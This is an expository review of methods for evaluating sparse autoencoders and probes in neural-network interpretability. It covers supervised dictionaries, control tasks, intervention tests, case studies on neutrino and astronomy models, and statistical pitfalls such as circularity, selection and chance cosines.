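A probe gives a direction for one concept at a time. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) use labels to build a whole dictionary, which they can compare with an SAE as a description of the same activations.

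Makelov and colleagues use indirect object identification as their example task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", GPT-2 Small should continue with "Mary". Three labels describe each prompt: the name that should come next, the repeated name, and the order of the two names. Earlier research had identified the attention heads that GPT-2 Small uses for this task, so Makelov and colleagues knew where to collect activations.

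They approximate each activation as

h ≈ h̄ + u₁ + u₂ + u₃

where h̄ is the average activation and each u is the vector for one label. The vector for "next name is Mary", for example, is the average activation over all prompts where Mary is the right answer, minus h̄. It is therefore a pattern. To change the answer from Mary to Mike, one subtracts Mary's vector from the activation and adds Mike's.

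Makelov and colleagues used three tests, the first of which measures **approximation**. They replaced the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions and checked whether the model still preferred Mary to John. They also did the reverse, keeping only the average and what the dictionary failed to explain, to see whether the preference disappeared.

The test of **control** is whether swapping a few dictionary entries changes the model's prediction in the same way as inserting an activation from a prompt with the new label. For an SAE, an algorithm chooses up to a fixed number of latents to remove or add for each prompt, so that the result is as close as possible to the new activation. An SAE can therefore pass without having a latent for "Mary", as long as some small set of latents produces the change.

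To measure interpretability, they used the F1 score to calculate how well each latent's activity matched a label. They also allowed combinations, such as a name together with its position or a group of up to ten names, because the model might divide the task differently from people. They then checked whether the latents that matched labels were the ones that mattered for the model's output.

The supervised dictionary did well at approximation, and its edits agreed with the real ones more than 80% of the time. Edits to the repeated name were less informative, because leaving the activation alone often gave the same prediction. The dictionary passes the basic interpretability test by construction, so passing is not evidence in its favor.

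SAEs trained on the task's own prompts were worse at approximation but could still be used to edit the order of the names and, to a small extent, the next name. These edits required changing more entries. With SAEs trained on ordinary web text, a noticeable effect often required changing 32 or more latents.

As a control, Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs on the task's prompts with the atoms fixed at their random starting values. SAEs that learned their atoms from the same prompts did much better. But SAEs trained on web text did only about as well as the controls, which had the advantage of training on the task. The web-text SAEs' limited success at editing is therefore little evidence that their atoms represented the right concepts.

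In the final version of the paper, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) report that two newer types of SAE, Gated and TopK, are competitive with the supervised dictionary at separating and controlling the labels. So the earlier shortfall was at least partly due to the type of SAE.

### Why an SAE can miss a concept that the model uses

The same experiments showed another way SAEs can miss a concept. One attention head carried both the next name and the repeated name, and removing either changed the model's preference between the names by a similar amount. SAEs of many sizes and sparsity levels found latents for individual next names but hardly any for repeated names.

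The vectors for the next names were slightly longer than those for repeated names. The more Makelov and colleagues shrank that part of the activation, the more latents the SAEs found for repeated names. This effect, which they call feature occlusion, suggests that an SAE can miss a concept that is important to the model because another concept in the same activation is slightly stronger. An SAE could presumably miss a readout direction for the same reason.

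They also found over-splitting, where an SAE divides a simple two-valued concept, such as the order of the names, among many latents with no clear meaning. One-to-one matching would penalise such an SAE even if several of its latents together represented the concept.

### Extending supervised dictionaries to larger models

Makelov and colleagues relied on a detailed map of how GPT-2 Small performs one task, but Venhoff and colleagues designed SAGE to work without one. SAGE starts with pairs of prompts that differ in one label, such as the next name. For each connection between attention heads, it estimates how much the output would change if the first prompt's activation were replaced with the second's.

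Testing every connection directly would take too long, so they estimate each one's effect by multiplying the difference between the two activations by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a small change. They average this estimate over 250 pairs and keep the connections with the largest effects. They then compute the label vectors from 10,000 prompts, as before, but let the strength of each vector vary between prompts.

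SAGE also avoids training a separate SAE for every attention head. It uses an SAE trained on the residual stream, on the assumption that the SAE's atoms capture anything important a head adds to the stream. It selects the active latents whose atoms align best with the head's output, then calculates the strengths that reconstruct that output most closely.

Venhoff and colleagues tested Pythia-70M, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2b on an induction task, which requires the model to continue a pattern from earlier in the text. The supervised dictionaries scored above 0.9 on approximation for all three models, and more than 80% of their edits succeeded. The SAEs did worse. In one group of connections in Gemma-2-2b, 16 changes to the latents produced the correct prediction in only 40–50% of cases. With two changes, an SAE with about 65,000 latents succeeded in 25% of cases and one with about 16,000 in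 around 5%.

The comparison favours the supervised dictionaries in two ways. They were built from the task's own prompts, while the SAEs were trained on general text. The SAEs' atoms were also learned from the residual stream but are used here to describe the output of single heads. Some of the gap may therefore come from the comparison method rather than the SAEs.

Successful edits show that the label vectors can control the model's behaviour on the task. This is good evidence that the vectors capture something the model uses, but not proof that the model divides the task into the same concepts. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests could miss a useful dictionary that divides the task differently.

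### Control tasks for probes

A probe can achieve high accuracy by learning the labels itself instead of relying on something the model has computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to detect this. They fitted probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then assigned a random part of speech to every distinct word and fitted the same kinds of probe to these labels. Because these labels are random, a probe can succeed only by memorising the label for each word.

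They define selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All four probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the larger neural network is nearly as accurate on random labels. This is a strong argument for using linear probes as references. Even so, the ordinary linear probe got 71.2% of the random labels right, so linear probes can also memorise a great deal.

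The choice of layer can also depend on the measure. A linear probe on ELMo's first layer was slightly more accurate than one on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but had lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may just make it easier to identify the word.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the method's main assumption, that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. Its prompting-based probe reached 74.48% on a control task with random labels, so the probe's selectivity was low, although other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite. One possible explanation is that a random label still depends on the word, and the activation contains information about the word.

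Researchers have since adapted control tasks to test for other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether inserting an activation from a model's written reasoning will help the model answer directly. Activations from earlier in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising an activation's position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average AUROC margin of about 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B.

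The first-letter probes that Chanin and colleagues trained could have memorised the answer for each word, since a word always has the same first letter. They tested the probes on a held-out 20% of the data. If no word appears in both the training and held-out data, memorisation cannot explain the probes' success.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, explains that low selectivity makes a probe's accuracy hard to interpret. But high selectivity does not show that the probe's weights point in the concept's direction, because selectivity depends only on accuracy, and the weights of a very accurate probe can point well away from that direction.

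### When two concepts occur together

Control tasks also fail to detect a probe that has learned a mixture of two real concepts. Suppose concepts A and B lie along perpendicular unit vectors s and d, respectively. If A and B always appear together in the training data, the labels for A don't distinguish s from d. A probe could use s + d, which has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each. It would be accurate, and it could be highly selective because it reads real information from the activation.

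The problem remains when the concepts only partly overlap. Suppose A is present in half of the examples, and B in 90% of the examples with A and 10% of those without it. The difference between the average activations with and without A is then s + 0.8d, which has a cosine of 0.78 with s. An SAE that separated the concepts perfectly would score just below the usual threshold of 0.8 against this reference.

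A linear classifier can do better here, because s alone separates the two groups. But if noise makes A harder to detect, the best classifier will also give some weight to d, since B is evidence for A.

Makelov and colleagues could use simple averages because they generated prompts in which the three labels were independent. When labels are not independent, they recommend using linear regression to predict the activations from all the labels at once. In the example with partial overlap, this regression would recover s and d exactly. However, it requires labels for both concepts, so it cannot include a concept that nobody has thought to label.

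### Do better predictions make probes better references?

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse probing of SAE latents with ordinary probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, mainly using Gemma-2-9b. The ordinary probes used the activations directly and included logistic regression, nearest neighbours and small neural networks.

To make the comparison fair, they imagined a researcher who picks whichever method does best on validation data, and tested whether adding SAE probes to the available methods would improve the researcher's results on new data. With plenty of balanced data, the researcher would choose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would fall slightly.

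Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement with as few as two training examples or with unbalanced classes. Scarce examples should favor SAEs, because a probe has very little to learn if one latent already represents the concept. When they randomly changed some of the labels, logistic regression on the activations did at least as well as an SAE probe.

SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data, such as text in another language. To find out why, Kantamneni and colleagues used a language model to rank eight selected latents by how relevant their descriptions were to the task. For a task about the phrase "living room", the top-ranked latent responded to mentions of living rooms, and the lowest-ranked one responded to scientific equipment. Keeping only the top latent raised the AUROC by 0.024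 on this task and by 0.052 on another about logical entailment. In both cases, the SAE had a useful latent, but the selection method also picked misleading ones.

These results are good evidence against using current SAEs as a general replacement for probes, but weaker evidence that SAEs fail to find the model's concepts. A probe learns from the labels, so it can combine many directions to fit any category people choose, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. The model may have no single concept for that category. A probe's better predictions therefore make it a good standard for measuring how much label information an activation contains, but not necessarily for judging which direction an atom should have.

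In June 2026, Liu and Han used sparse probing to test ICA on GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2b and Qwen 3.5 2B. They used eight datasets and two layers per model, and split each component into a positive and a negative side because its sign is arbitrary. ICA was competitive with public SAEs, even though it can't have more components than the activation has dimensions. It consistently beat PCA, which has the same limit, so its axes seem to concentrate information about the labels better than PCA's.

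Liu and Han then looked for the SAE atom closest to each ICA direction. Most directions had only a moderate match. The median examples from a sample of components had cosines between 0.42 and 0.44, though some reached about 0.7. Two methods can therefore find noticeably different directions and still do about equally well on sparse probing. ICA also did well on Targeted Probe Perturbation, but Chanin audited that test and found it unreliable.

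### Which readouts survive compression

One can test whether a linear readout still works after an SAE has compressed and reconstructed the activations, instead of whether each atom matches a labelled concept. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) studies this for all possible readouts at once, where a readout is a ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large weights).

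Let X hold one activation per row for n examples, and let y hold the value to predict for each example. The best ridge readout makes the predictions

K_X y, where K_X = X(XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀ

and λ sets the size of the penalty. If the SAE reconstructs X as X̂, the distortion for y is the squared difference between K_X y and K_X̂ y. Both readouts are fitted separately, so this measures whether the information is still available to a new readout.

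Deshpande proves that two reconstructions can have the same error and sparsity but preserve different readouts. For example, suppose two SAEs reconstruct the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1). One reconstructs (1, 0) as (1.5, 0) and (0, 1) perfectly. The other reconstructs (1, 0) perfectly and (0, 1) as (0, 1.5). Both have a total squared error of 0.25 and use one latent per activation.

| | Original | First SAE | Second SAE |
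|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction for example 1 when y = (1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Prediction for example 2 when y = (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The first SAE preserves the second readout exactly but distorts the first, and the second SAE does the opposite. Their average distortion over the two readouts is also the same. Reconstruction error and sparsity therefore cannot determine which labels a probe can still predict.

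Deshpande's method adds a distortion penalty to the usual training objective. It estimates the distortion using random values of y, so it does not need labels. In three pairs of training runs on GPT-2 Small, it reduced distortion on new data by 10.6–11.4% compared with ordinary training, with slightly lower reconstruction error. It preserved 67–69% of the random readouts tested clearly better than ordinary training did, and 9–10% clearly worse.

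The improvement did not make individual latents better at detecting labelled concepts. Deshpande trained one pair of SAEs on Pythia-160M and tested them on 113 tasks, using probes limited to five latents. The new method's average AUROC was 0.004 lower (95% confidence interval: 0.001 to 0.007 lower). One pair of SAEs is not enough to establish a general disadvantage, but the result does not support the idea that preserving readouts also isolates concepts.

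A refitted readout can also hide damage that would matter to the model's own output head. If an SAE rotated every activation in the same way, refitted ridge readouts would make the same predictions, but the model's fixed readout weights would no longer match the activations. Deshpande keeps the ordinary reconstruction error in the objective to prevent this.

He also inserted the reconstructions into GPT-2 Small without changing its weights. On ordinary text, the new method's reconstructions kept the output slightly closer to the original model's than those from ordinary training did. On the indirect object task, however, the model's accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower with the new method in all three pairs.

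## Intervention tests: whether the output head uses the matched direction

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends testing whether a model uses a concept by changing the information about that concept and checking whether later computations change as expected. Neither a high cosine nor an accurate probe shows that the model uses the concept.

### Why alignment does not show use

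If the output head is linear, the readout weights may seem to settle the matter, since they give the exact effect of any step that a researcher adds to the last activation. In practice, however, an atom's contribution also depends on how active its latent is. If an SAE's atoms are d₁, d₂ and so on, with strengths z₁, z₂ and so on, then apart from a constant and the reconstruction error,

w·h ≈ z₁(w·d₁) + z₂(w·d₂) + …

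An atom with w·d = 2 contributes nothing to the score when its latent is zero, but an atom with w·d = 0.5 contributes 3 when its latent is 6.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested whether Gemma-2-9b-Instruct uses the direction of a linear probe that separates true statements from false ones. They ranked 16,384 latents at layer 20 by how well their atoms aligned with the probe. Removing the top 16 changed the model's true-or-false answer for 6.1% of statements, compared with 0.8% for random latents. They then chose 16 latents by their contribution to the probe's output, which depends on strength as well as alignment. Removing these changed 17.6% of answers, almost as many as removing the whole probe direction (18.1%). Only three latents were in both sets. The model did use the probe's direction, but removing the best-aligned latents had only about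 a third of the effect of removing the whole direction. The experiment covers one model, one layer and one SAE.

A matched atom may even belong to a latent that is never active when the concept is present. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, found this in a toy network that stores 22 planted concepts in eight dimensions. In a well-trained SAE, every concept had an atom with an absolute cosine of at least 0.90, but for two concepts, the matched atom's latent stayed at zero whenever the concept appeared alone. The network had stored these two concepts in directions nearly opposite to those of two others. The SAE used one atom for each opposing pair, and because latents cannot go negative, each atom's latent detected only one of the two concepts. Keeping the sign of the cosine would have revealed both failures.

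In a deliberately poor SAE, the atoms matched to 17 of the 22 concepts (77%) were never active. The paper's abstract describes these as passing the 0.90 threshold, but only one of them did. In a later run, 3 of the 18 matches above the threshold were inactive. These results come from one toy network with few concepts, so they show that the failure can happen, but not how common it is in real models.

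### Removal, writing and dose-response tests

The main intervention tests replace a latent's strength z with another value z*, so that the activation becomes

h′ = h + (z* − z)d

The rest of the model then runs as usual. For removal, z* is zero, which tests whether the output depends on the latent. For writing, z* comes from a different kind of input, such as one where the concept is present, which tests whether imposing the concept changes the output as expected. In a dose-response test, the researcher multiplies z by several factors and compares the outputs. If the head uses the latent as a measure of how strongly the concept is present, the output should move steadily in one direction as z grows. Steering, a looser form of writing, adds a fixed multiple of any direction to the activation, so it doesn't need an SAE.

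Almost any change to an activation can disturb the output, so each test needs controls. Researchers make the same change to other latents that are active about as often or as strongly, as Cho and colleagues did for single-token latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), removing nine latents linked to one task cut a language model's accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine others that were active about as often and as strongly left it at 93.6% on average. The difference is strong evidence that the model used the chosen latents for the task.

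Controls matter even more when the intervention is large. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested which grammatical properties the language model BERT uses to predict words. For each property, they fitted a linear classifier, removed the directions it relied on, and repeated this until no linear classifier did noticeably better than guessing the most common label. For detailed part-of-speech labels, they had to remove 585 of 768 dimensions, and word-prediction accuracy fell from 94.1% to 12.3%. Removing 585 random directions also lowered accuracy, to 56.5%, which suggests that much of the fall was not specific to part-of-speech information.

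They also found that BERT represents a property it does not seem to use at that point. A probe could tell with 85.1% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59.3% for guessing. Removing this information slightly improved word prediction, from 94.0% to 94.2%.

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) sets two standards for an intervention: it should change the target concept completely and leave other concepts alone. After removing part-of-speech information from BERT, Elazar and colleagues checked for unintended damage by giving back the correct part-of-speech labels and retraining the model's final step. Accuracy recovered to 92.7%, which suggests that the removal had destroyed little else that BERT needed.

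A model may still use a concept even if removing a direction for it has no effect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that other directions or pathways may carry the same information. Later layers can also restore erased information. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026), a linear probe could predict 90% of the variance in objects' spatial extent before one direction was erased in the first block, and none afterward. After the attention step in the next block, a new probe could predict 91%.

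*Many Are My Names* (2026) explains that writing is less vulnerable to this problem because it adds a signal instead of removing one of several copies. In Bal's toy network, removing the inactive atoms did nothing, but forcing them to negative values raised the output for the right concepts. However, writing can produce activations that the model would never reach on its own. In *SteerCheck* (2026), random directions nearly perpendicular to a steering vector still had 26.5% of its effect when scaled to change the model's overall output distribution as much as the vector did.

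### A neutrino model and its validated latents

In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) used removal, writing and dose-response tests on PolarBERT. This model processes data from IceCube, a telescope in the Antarctic ice that records the light that neutrinos cause there. PolarBERT turns the light pulses from one event into an activation of 256 numbers. An output head predicts the neutrino's direction from this activation alone, so no information can bypass an intervention on the activation.

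They trained an SAE with 1,024 latents, about 16 of them active at a time, on activations from 750,000 simulated events. Replacing an activation with the SAE's reconstruction moved the predicted direction by only 0.65° on average. Replacing the activation with the average activation moved the prediction by 56.4°, which is a reference point for judging the other interventions.

Before testing whether the head used a latent, Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues checked whether the latent represented a concept. The association test measured how well it distinguished events with a property from events without it. The main candidates needed an AUROC of at least 0.75 and were then tested again on new events. The selectivity test repeated the comparison on events matched for the number of pulses, the total light, the number of high-quality pulses and the neutrino's true direction. This ruled out latents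 that only tracked something correlated with the property.

Most of the 1,024 latents corresponded to none of the concepts tested. The best one responded to bright, clean events, which have plenty of light and mostly high-quality pulses. Its AUROC was 0.91 on new events and 0.79 after matching. Another validated latent responded to events dominated by auxiliary pulses, which the detector records in less detail and which are more likely to be noise.

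A third latent was more active on average for brighter events, but its activation barely separated individual bright events from dim ones (AUROC 0.53), so it failed validation as a concept.

### The same latents under two heads

Removing the bright-clean latent increased the direction head's error by 0.034°, compared with 0.024° for control latents that were active about as often. The latent therefore did not count as used, which required an increase of at least 0.05° that clearly exceeded the controls. Removing a group of 194 latents that were more active on cleaner events had no effect, so the head was not relying on other members of that group instead. Writing values from clean events into auxiliary-dominated ones, or the reverse, affected the head no more than the controls did.

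By contrast, removing the brightness latent that had failed validation raised the error by 15.0° on bright clean events and 10.9° on dim clean ones. In the dose-response test, strengthening or weakening the latent from its natural level increased the error. The direction head therefore depends on this latent, but does not use it as a measure of brightness.

The figures of 0.034° and 56.4° are not directly comparable, because the first is how much the error grew and the second is how far the prediction moved. A removal that moved predictions towards the truth as often as away from it would leave the average error unchanged. The result for the brightness latent at least shows that the error measure can detect large effects.

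Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues then froze PolarBERT and trained a second head, a small neural network, to predict the size of the direction error from the same activation. This head outputs its prediction as the natural logarithm of one plus the error in degrees.

| Latents removed | Change in direction head's error | Change in second head's output |
|---|---|---|
| Bright-clean latent | +0.03° | +0.31 |
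| Group of 194 clean latents | −0.02° | +0.78 |
| Auxiliary latent | 0.00° | −0.06 |
| Group of 135 auxiliary latents | −0.01° | −0.09 |

A change of +0.31 multiplies one plus the predicted error by about 1.36. The signs make physical sense, since a clean event with plenty of light should be easier to reconstruct. The second head is also accurate. Keeping the 20% of events with the lowest predicted error reduced the median direction error from 51.3° to 3.2°, while keeping the brightest 20% reduced it to 20.2°.

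In SAEs trained from four different random seeds, the bright-clean latent had a clear effect on the second head and no detectable effect on the direction head. The single auxiliary latent affected the second head enough to count in only one of the three SAEs that had one. In one SAE, removing the clean group changed the direction head's output by about 10°, because the group included a latent that was important for reconstruction but had not passed as a concept.

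PolarBERT's original training included predicting the total light, so it had learned about brightness before it was trained to predict directions. A linear probe explained 99.7% of the variance in total light before the direction training and 96.0% afterwards. Activations can therefore keep information from earlier training that the current head doesn't use.

A head's weights are ground truth only about that head. The bright-clean latent would be irrelevant by the direction head's weights but a success by the second head's, although neither the latent nor the activation has changed. The same applies to a language model's unembedding, which is one of many heads that someone could train on the same activation. A latent that the unembedding does not use may still hold information that another head would need.

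### Directions that matter but have no name

Both of PolarBERT's heads are nonlinear, so neither has a fixed set of readout rows. The nearest equivalent is the Jacobian J, the matrix of how much each output changes when each coordinate of the activation changes slightly, which for a linear head is always the readout matrix W. PolarBERT's J varies with the input, so Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues averaged JᵀJ over 8,000 events to find the direction with the largest average effect on the output.

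For the direction head, this direction accounted for 98% of the total sensitivity, and two separate sets of events gave nearly the same result. None of the validated latents had a cosine above 0.15 with this direction. The low cosines alone are weak evidence that the head does not use these latents, because atoms are patterns and the sensitive direction is a filter. The removal tests are better evidence for this.

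The 98% figure also comes mostly from a minority of very sensitive events. For the median event, the direction accounted for none of the head's sensitivity. The second head was more consistent, with its main direction accounting for 77% of the sensitivity for the median event.

An SAE trained to reconstruct activations might also divide them in a way that does not suit the head. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, instead trained SAEs to preserve the model's output. They inserted the SAE's reconstruction into the model, ran the remaining layers, and penalised any difference from the original output distribution. On GPT-2 Small, these SAEs needed fewer than half as many active latents as ordinary ones to preserve the same performance. However, preserving the output is evidently not enough to determine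 a single set of directions, because SAEs trained this way from different random seeds learned quite different atoms unless the training also penalised changes to the activations in later layers.

Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues trained four such SAEs for the direction head. Two were trained only to preserve the head's output. These contained 16 and 11 latents whose removal affected the head, but none of those latents passed validation for any concept. Neither SAE had a latent that could detect bright, clean events; the best AUROC was 0.53.

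The other two SAEs also had to reconstruct the activation. Each had a good bright-clean latent, with an AUROC of 0.87 or 0.88, but removing it did not affect the head. Each also had six latents that affected the head, but none of these passed validation. Keeping only latents with recognisable meanings would therefore have discarded the ones the head depended on.

These latents may still have a meaning that the tests missed, because the list of concepts was finite and validation looked for a single latent that represented each one. A linear probe predicted the neutrino's direction almost as well as the head did, with a mean error of 61.0° against 59.0°, so the activation contains the direction. Yet no single latent passed validation for it. The head may be using a familiar quantity that the SAE spreads over many latents.

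### Fifteen dictionaries and a simple subtraction

In *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model*, Kendiukhov (2026) used steering to compare SAEs with simpler methods. The model, AION-1, estimates galaxies' properties from images and other data, including a map of where the survey's software detected objects. AION-1 relies heavily on this map. When Kendiukhov shifted the map by 25 pixels without changing the image, the estimated brightness of a typical galaxy fell by 79%.

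To find a direction that could undo this effect, Kendiukhov ran the model with the shifted map, added a direction to the activation halfway through the encoder, and measured how much of the lost brightness came back:

recovery = (steered estimate − shifted estimate) / (correct estimate − shifted estimate)

The simplest direction was the difference in means between the correct and shifted maps, the same kind of pattern that Pahde and colleagues proposed for concept vectors. For each SAE, Kendiukhov built a direction from the latents whose activity differed most between the two conditions. All directions had the same length.

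| Direction | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Random | 13.4% |
| 15 SAEs | 26.0–74.7% (median 52.2%) |
| Difference in means | 64.3% |
| PCA, with 16, 32 or 64 components | 68.1–73.4% |

Every SAE did better than the random direction, so all of them had captured something relevant. But 13 of the 15 did worse than the difference in means, which takes a single subtraction to compute. Only one SAE did better than PCA when PCA used as many components as the SAE had active latents.

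Three SAEs that differed only in random seed, each with 2,048 latents and 32 active at a time, recovered 45.5%, 62.8% and 63.9%. A researcher who tested only one SAE could therefore have reached very different conclusions about the method, depending on the seed.

Reconstruction quality did not predict which SAEs would steer well. The SAE with the best reconstruction left 2.3% of the variance unexplained and recovered 53.5% of the lost brightness. The one that steered best left 6.7% unexplained and recovered 74.7%.

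The comparison favors the difference in means, which comes directly from the contrast that the test tries to reverse. Kendiukhov also tested only one layer and selected SAE latents by their activity, not by their effect on the output. Better selection might improve the SAEs' results. The figures apply only to a steering strength fixed in advance. At higher strengths, even the random direction restored up to 48% of the lost brightness, so a high recovery there would be weak evidence that a direction carries the effect.

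## Circularity and chance: how a method can pass without discovering anything

A random direction can succeed in a comparison with reference directions, just as it can in strong steering. A good score is evidence for a discovery method only if a method that had discovered nothing would probably have scored worse.

Bayes' rule makes this precise. When a method passes, the odds that it is a good one rise by a factor of

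P(pass | good method) / P(pass | poor method)

If good methods pass 95% of the time and poor ones 90%, a pass multiplies the odds that a method is good by 1.06, which is almost no evidence. If poor methods pass only 20% of the time, a pass multiplies those odds by 4.75.

A poor method can pass in four ways. The model's training may have fitted the activations to the output head (shared origin). The discovery method may have used the references in its training (shared objective). The same labels may have been used to pick a latent from thousands and then to score it (selection). Finally, a direction may match a reference by luck (chance).

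### Shared origin

A network learns its readout weights and its activations together. After neural collapse, each activation, once centred, points along its class's readout row.

A dictionary can pass without discovering anything. Suppose a collapsed classifier has ten equally common classes. Someone picks 100 images at random, subtracts the overall average from their activations, and uses the results as atoms. There is a 99.97% probability that the images include all ten classes, in which case every centred readout row has a cosine of 1 with some atom.

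The charge of circularity generalises from cases like this:

1. Training brings the activations and the readout rows into line with each other.
2. Differences between classes therefore dominate the last activation.
3. Discovery methods favour whatever dominates the activation.
4. They will therefore find the readout rows, whether or not they can find any other concept.
5. So a match is no evidence that a method can discover concepts.

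The comparison can be defended as a test that a method must pass but that doesn't prove it works. The model certainly uses its readout rows, and they are often among the easiest directions to find, so a method that misses them is unlikely to find directions that are harder to detect. A method that passes still needs harder tests.

The circularity charge is strongest for classifiers trained long past zero error and weaker for language models, where Wu and Papyan found no sign that direct alignment between class averages and readout rows strengthens with scale. The step from 3 to 4 can also fail, as it does for PCA in a collapsed network, so a comparison can still separate some methods from others even when the first three premises hold.

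The defence also tacitly assumes that a good method would pass. This is reasonable when a class's score depends on a single concept and the researcher compares filters with filters, but not when the class's row of readout weights combines several concepts that a good method would separate.

To control for shared origin, a researcher can run trivial methods on the same activations, such as PCA, k-means clustering or the random sample of activations described above. If these match the readout rows as well as an SAE does, the match is due to the layer rather than the SAE.

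### Shared objective

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VASAE*, built an SAE whose atoms lie close to token embeddings by design. They add an anchor term to the usual reconstruction loss:

−λ × (average over atoms of the highest cosine with any token embedding)

Minimising the loss pulls each atom towards its nearest token, which then serves as the atom's name. λ sets the strength of this pull. The method was compared with a standard SAE and with one whose atoms are the embeddings themselves. Each dictionary for GPT-2 Small had 50,257 atoms, one per token in the vocabulary, with 32 latents active at a time.

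| GPT-2 Small | Standard SAE | VASAE | Atoms fixed to embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance, average over layers | 0.965 | 0.965 | −0.434 |
| Atoms with a cosine of at least 0.8 to a token | None | 89–94% in layers 0–10, 68.5% in layer 11 | All |

GPT-2 Small uses one matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the anchors are also the readout rows. This dictionary would score extremely well against the readout weights, but the score would mostly measure the anchor term. Zhang and colleagues do not grade the dictionary this way, and they caution that a token name is only a starting point and does not explain what a latent does.

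It is still striking that the two dictionaries explain the same share of the variance, given that one has most of its atoms on token directions and the other has none. This could be partly because the count includes atoms whose latents are never active. Those latents contribute nothing to the reconstruction, so the anchor term can move their atoms onto tokens without affecting it.

Zhang and colleagues used an anchor term 50 times as strong in Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 0, 92.8% of atoms passed the 0.8 cutoff, but alignment was lower in the middle layer they examined and limited in the last one. The anchors were Llama's input embeddings, so a comparison with its separate unembedding would be fairer.

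The problem is harder to notice when the references enter indirectly, as when an SAE is trained on the model's scores or to preserve the head's output. In another experiment, Xiao and Wilson built a 192-atom SAE for a decision-making network and fixed one atom in advance for each action the network could take. They used the dictionary for steering, which is legitimate, but anyone comparing it with the network's readout rows would have to leave out the fixed atoms.

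One control is to anchor the atoms to half of the vocabulary, then test how many lie close to tokens in the other half. Related forms such as "street" and "Street" should stay in the same half, since their embeddings are probably similar. Setting λ to zero gives a second baseline.

### Selection

Suppose an SAE has 16,384 latents and none is related to a given label, so each classifies a text correctly half the time. On 100 labelled texts, the best latent will still get about 70% right by chance. On new texts, the same latent will get about 50%. If the best latent were selected on 1,200 texts instead, it would get only about 56% of them right, so the inflation shrinks with more data but does not disappear.

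This can happen even if the SAE never sees a label during training. *TaxoSAE* (2026) includes SAEs with 10,000 latents trained without labels, but then uses labels to find the latent that responds most distinctively to each category. As a control, it also assigns latents to categories at random, which shows how well an unselected latent does. Measuring how much selection inflates the score would also require shuffling the labels and picking the best latent for the shuffled labels.

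The simplest remedy is to choose latents on one set of examples and score them on another, as *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) does. Even so, the share of latents that showed one of the effects it studied appeared to depend more on the selection rule than on the dictionary. Separate data remove the inflation, but the result still describes only the kind of latent that the rule tends to select.

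*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses a statistical method called knockoffs. For each latent, the method generates an artificial copy that relates to the other latents in the same way but carries no extra information about the label. It selects a latent only if it is more useful than its copy for predicting the label, by a wide enough margin. Among 512 highly active latents in the small language model Pythia-70M, it selected 129 for recognising sentiment, with a target of at most 10% false selections on average.

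Meeting that target depends on an accurate model of how the latents vary. Enkhbayar uses a bell curve, a rough fit for latents that are zero most of the time. Enkhbayar also concludes that the other 75% of the latents carry no relevant signal. This does not follow, because the method limits false discoveries but not the number of relevant latents it misses.

Splitting the data does not solve the problem for readout rows. A researcher who reports the atom closest to each row has used the row both to choose the atom and to score it, and there is no second sample of the row to test on. The researcher can test whether the latent is active on new inputs of the class, but to judge the cosine itself, they need to know how high it would be by chance.

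### How high a cosine can be by chance

In d dimensions, the cosine between a fixed direction and a random one roughly follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. The probability that it exceeds a value τ is at most about exp(−dτ²/2), a bound that Korznikov and colleagues also use. With m random atoms, the expected number above τ is therefore at most m·exp(−dτ²/2), which equals 1 when

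τ = √(2 ln m / d)

This slightly overestimates the average best cosine that one reference will get by chance. With 16,384 atoms in 768 dimensions, the estimate is 0.16, while the true average is about 0.14.

| Atoms | Dimensions | Chance cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 768 | 0.16 |
| 73,728 | 2,304 | 0.10 |
| 131,072 | 4,096 | 0.08 |
| 3,200 | 100 | 0.40 |

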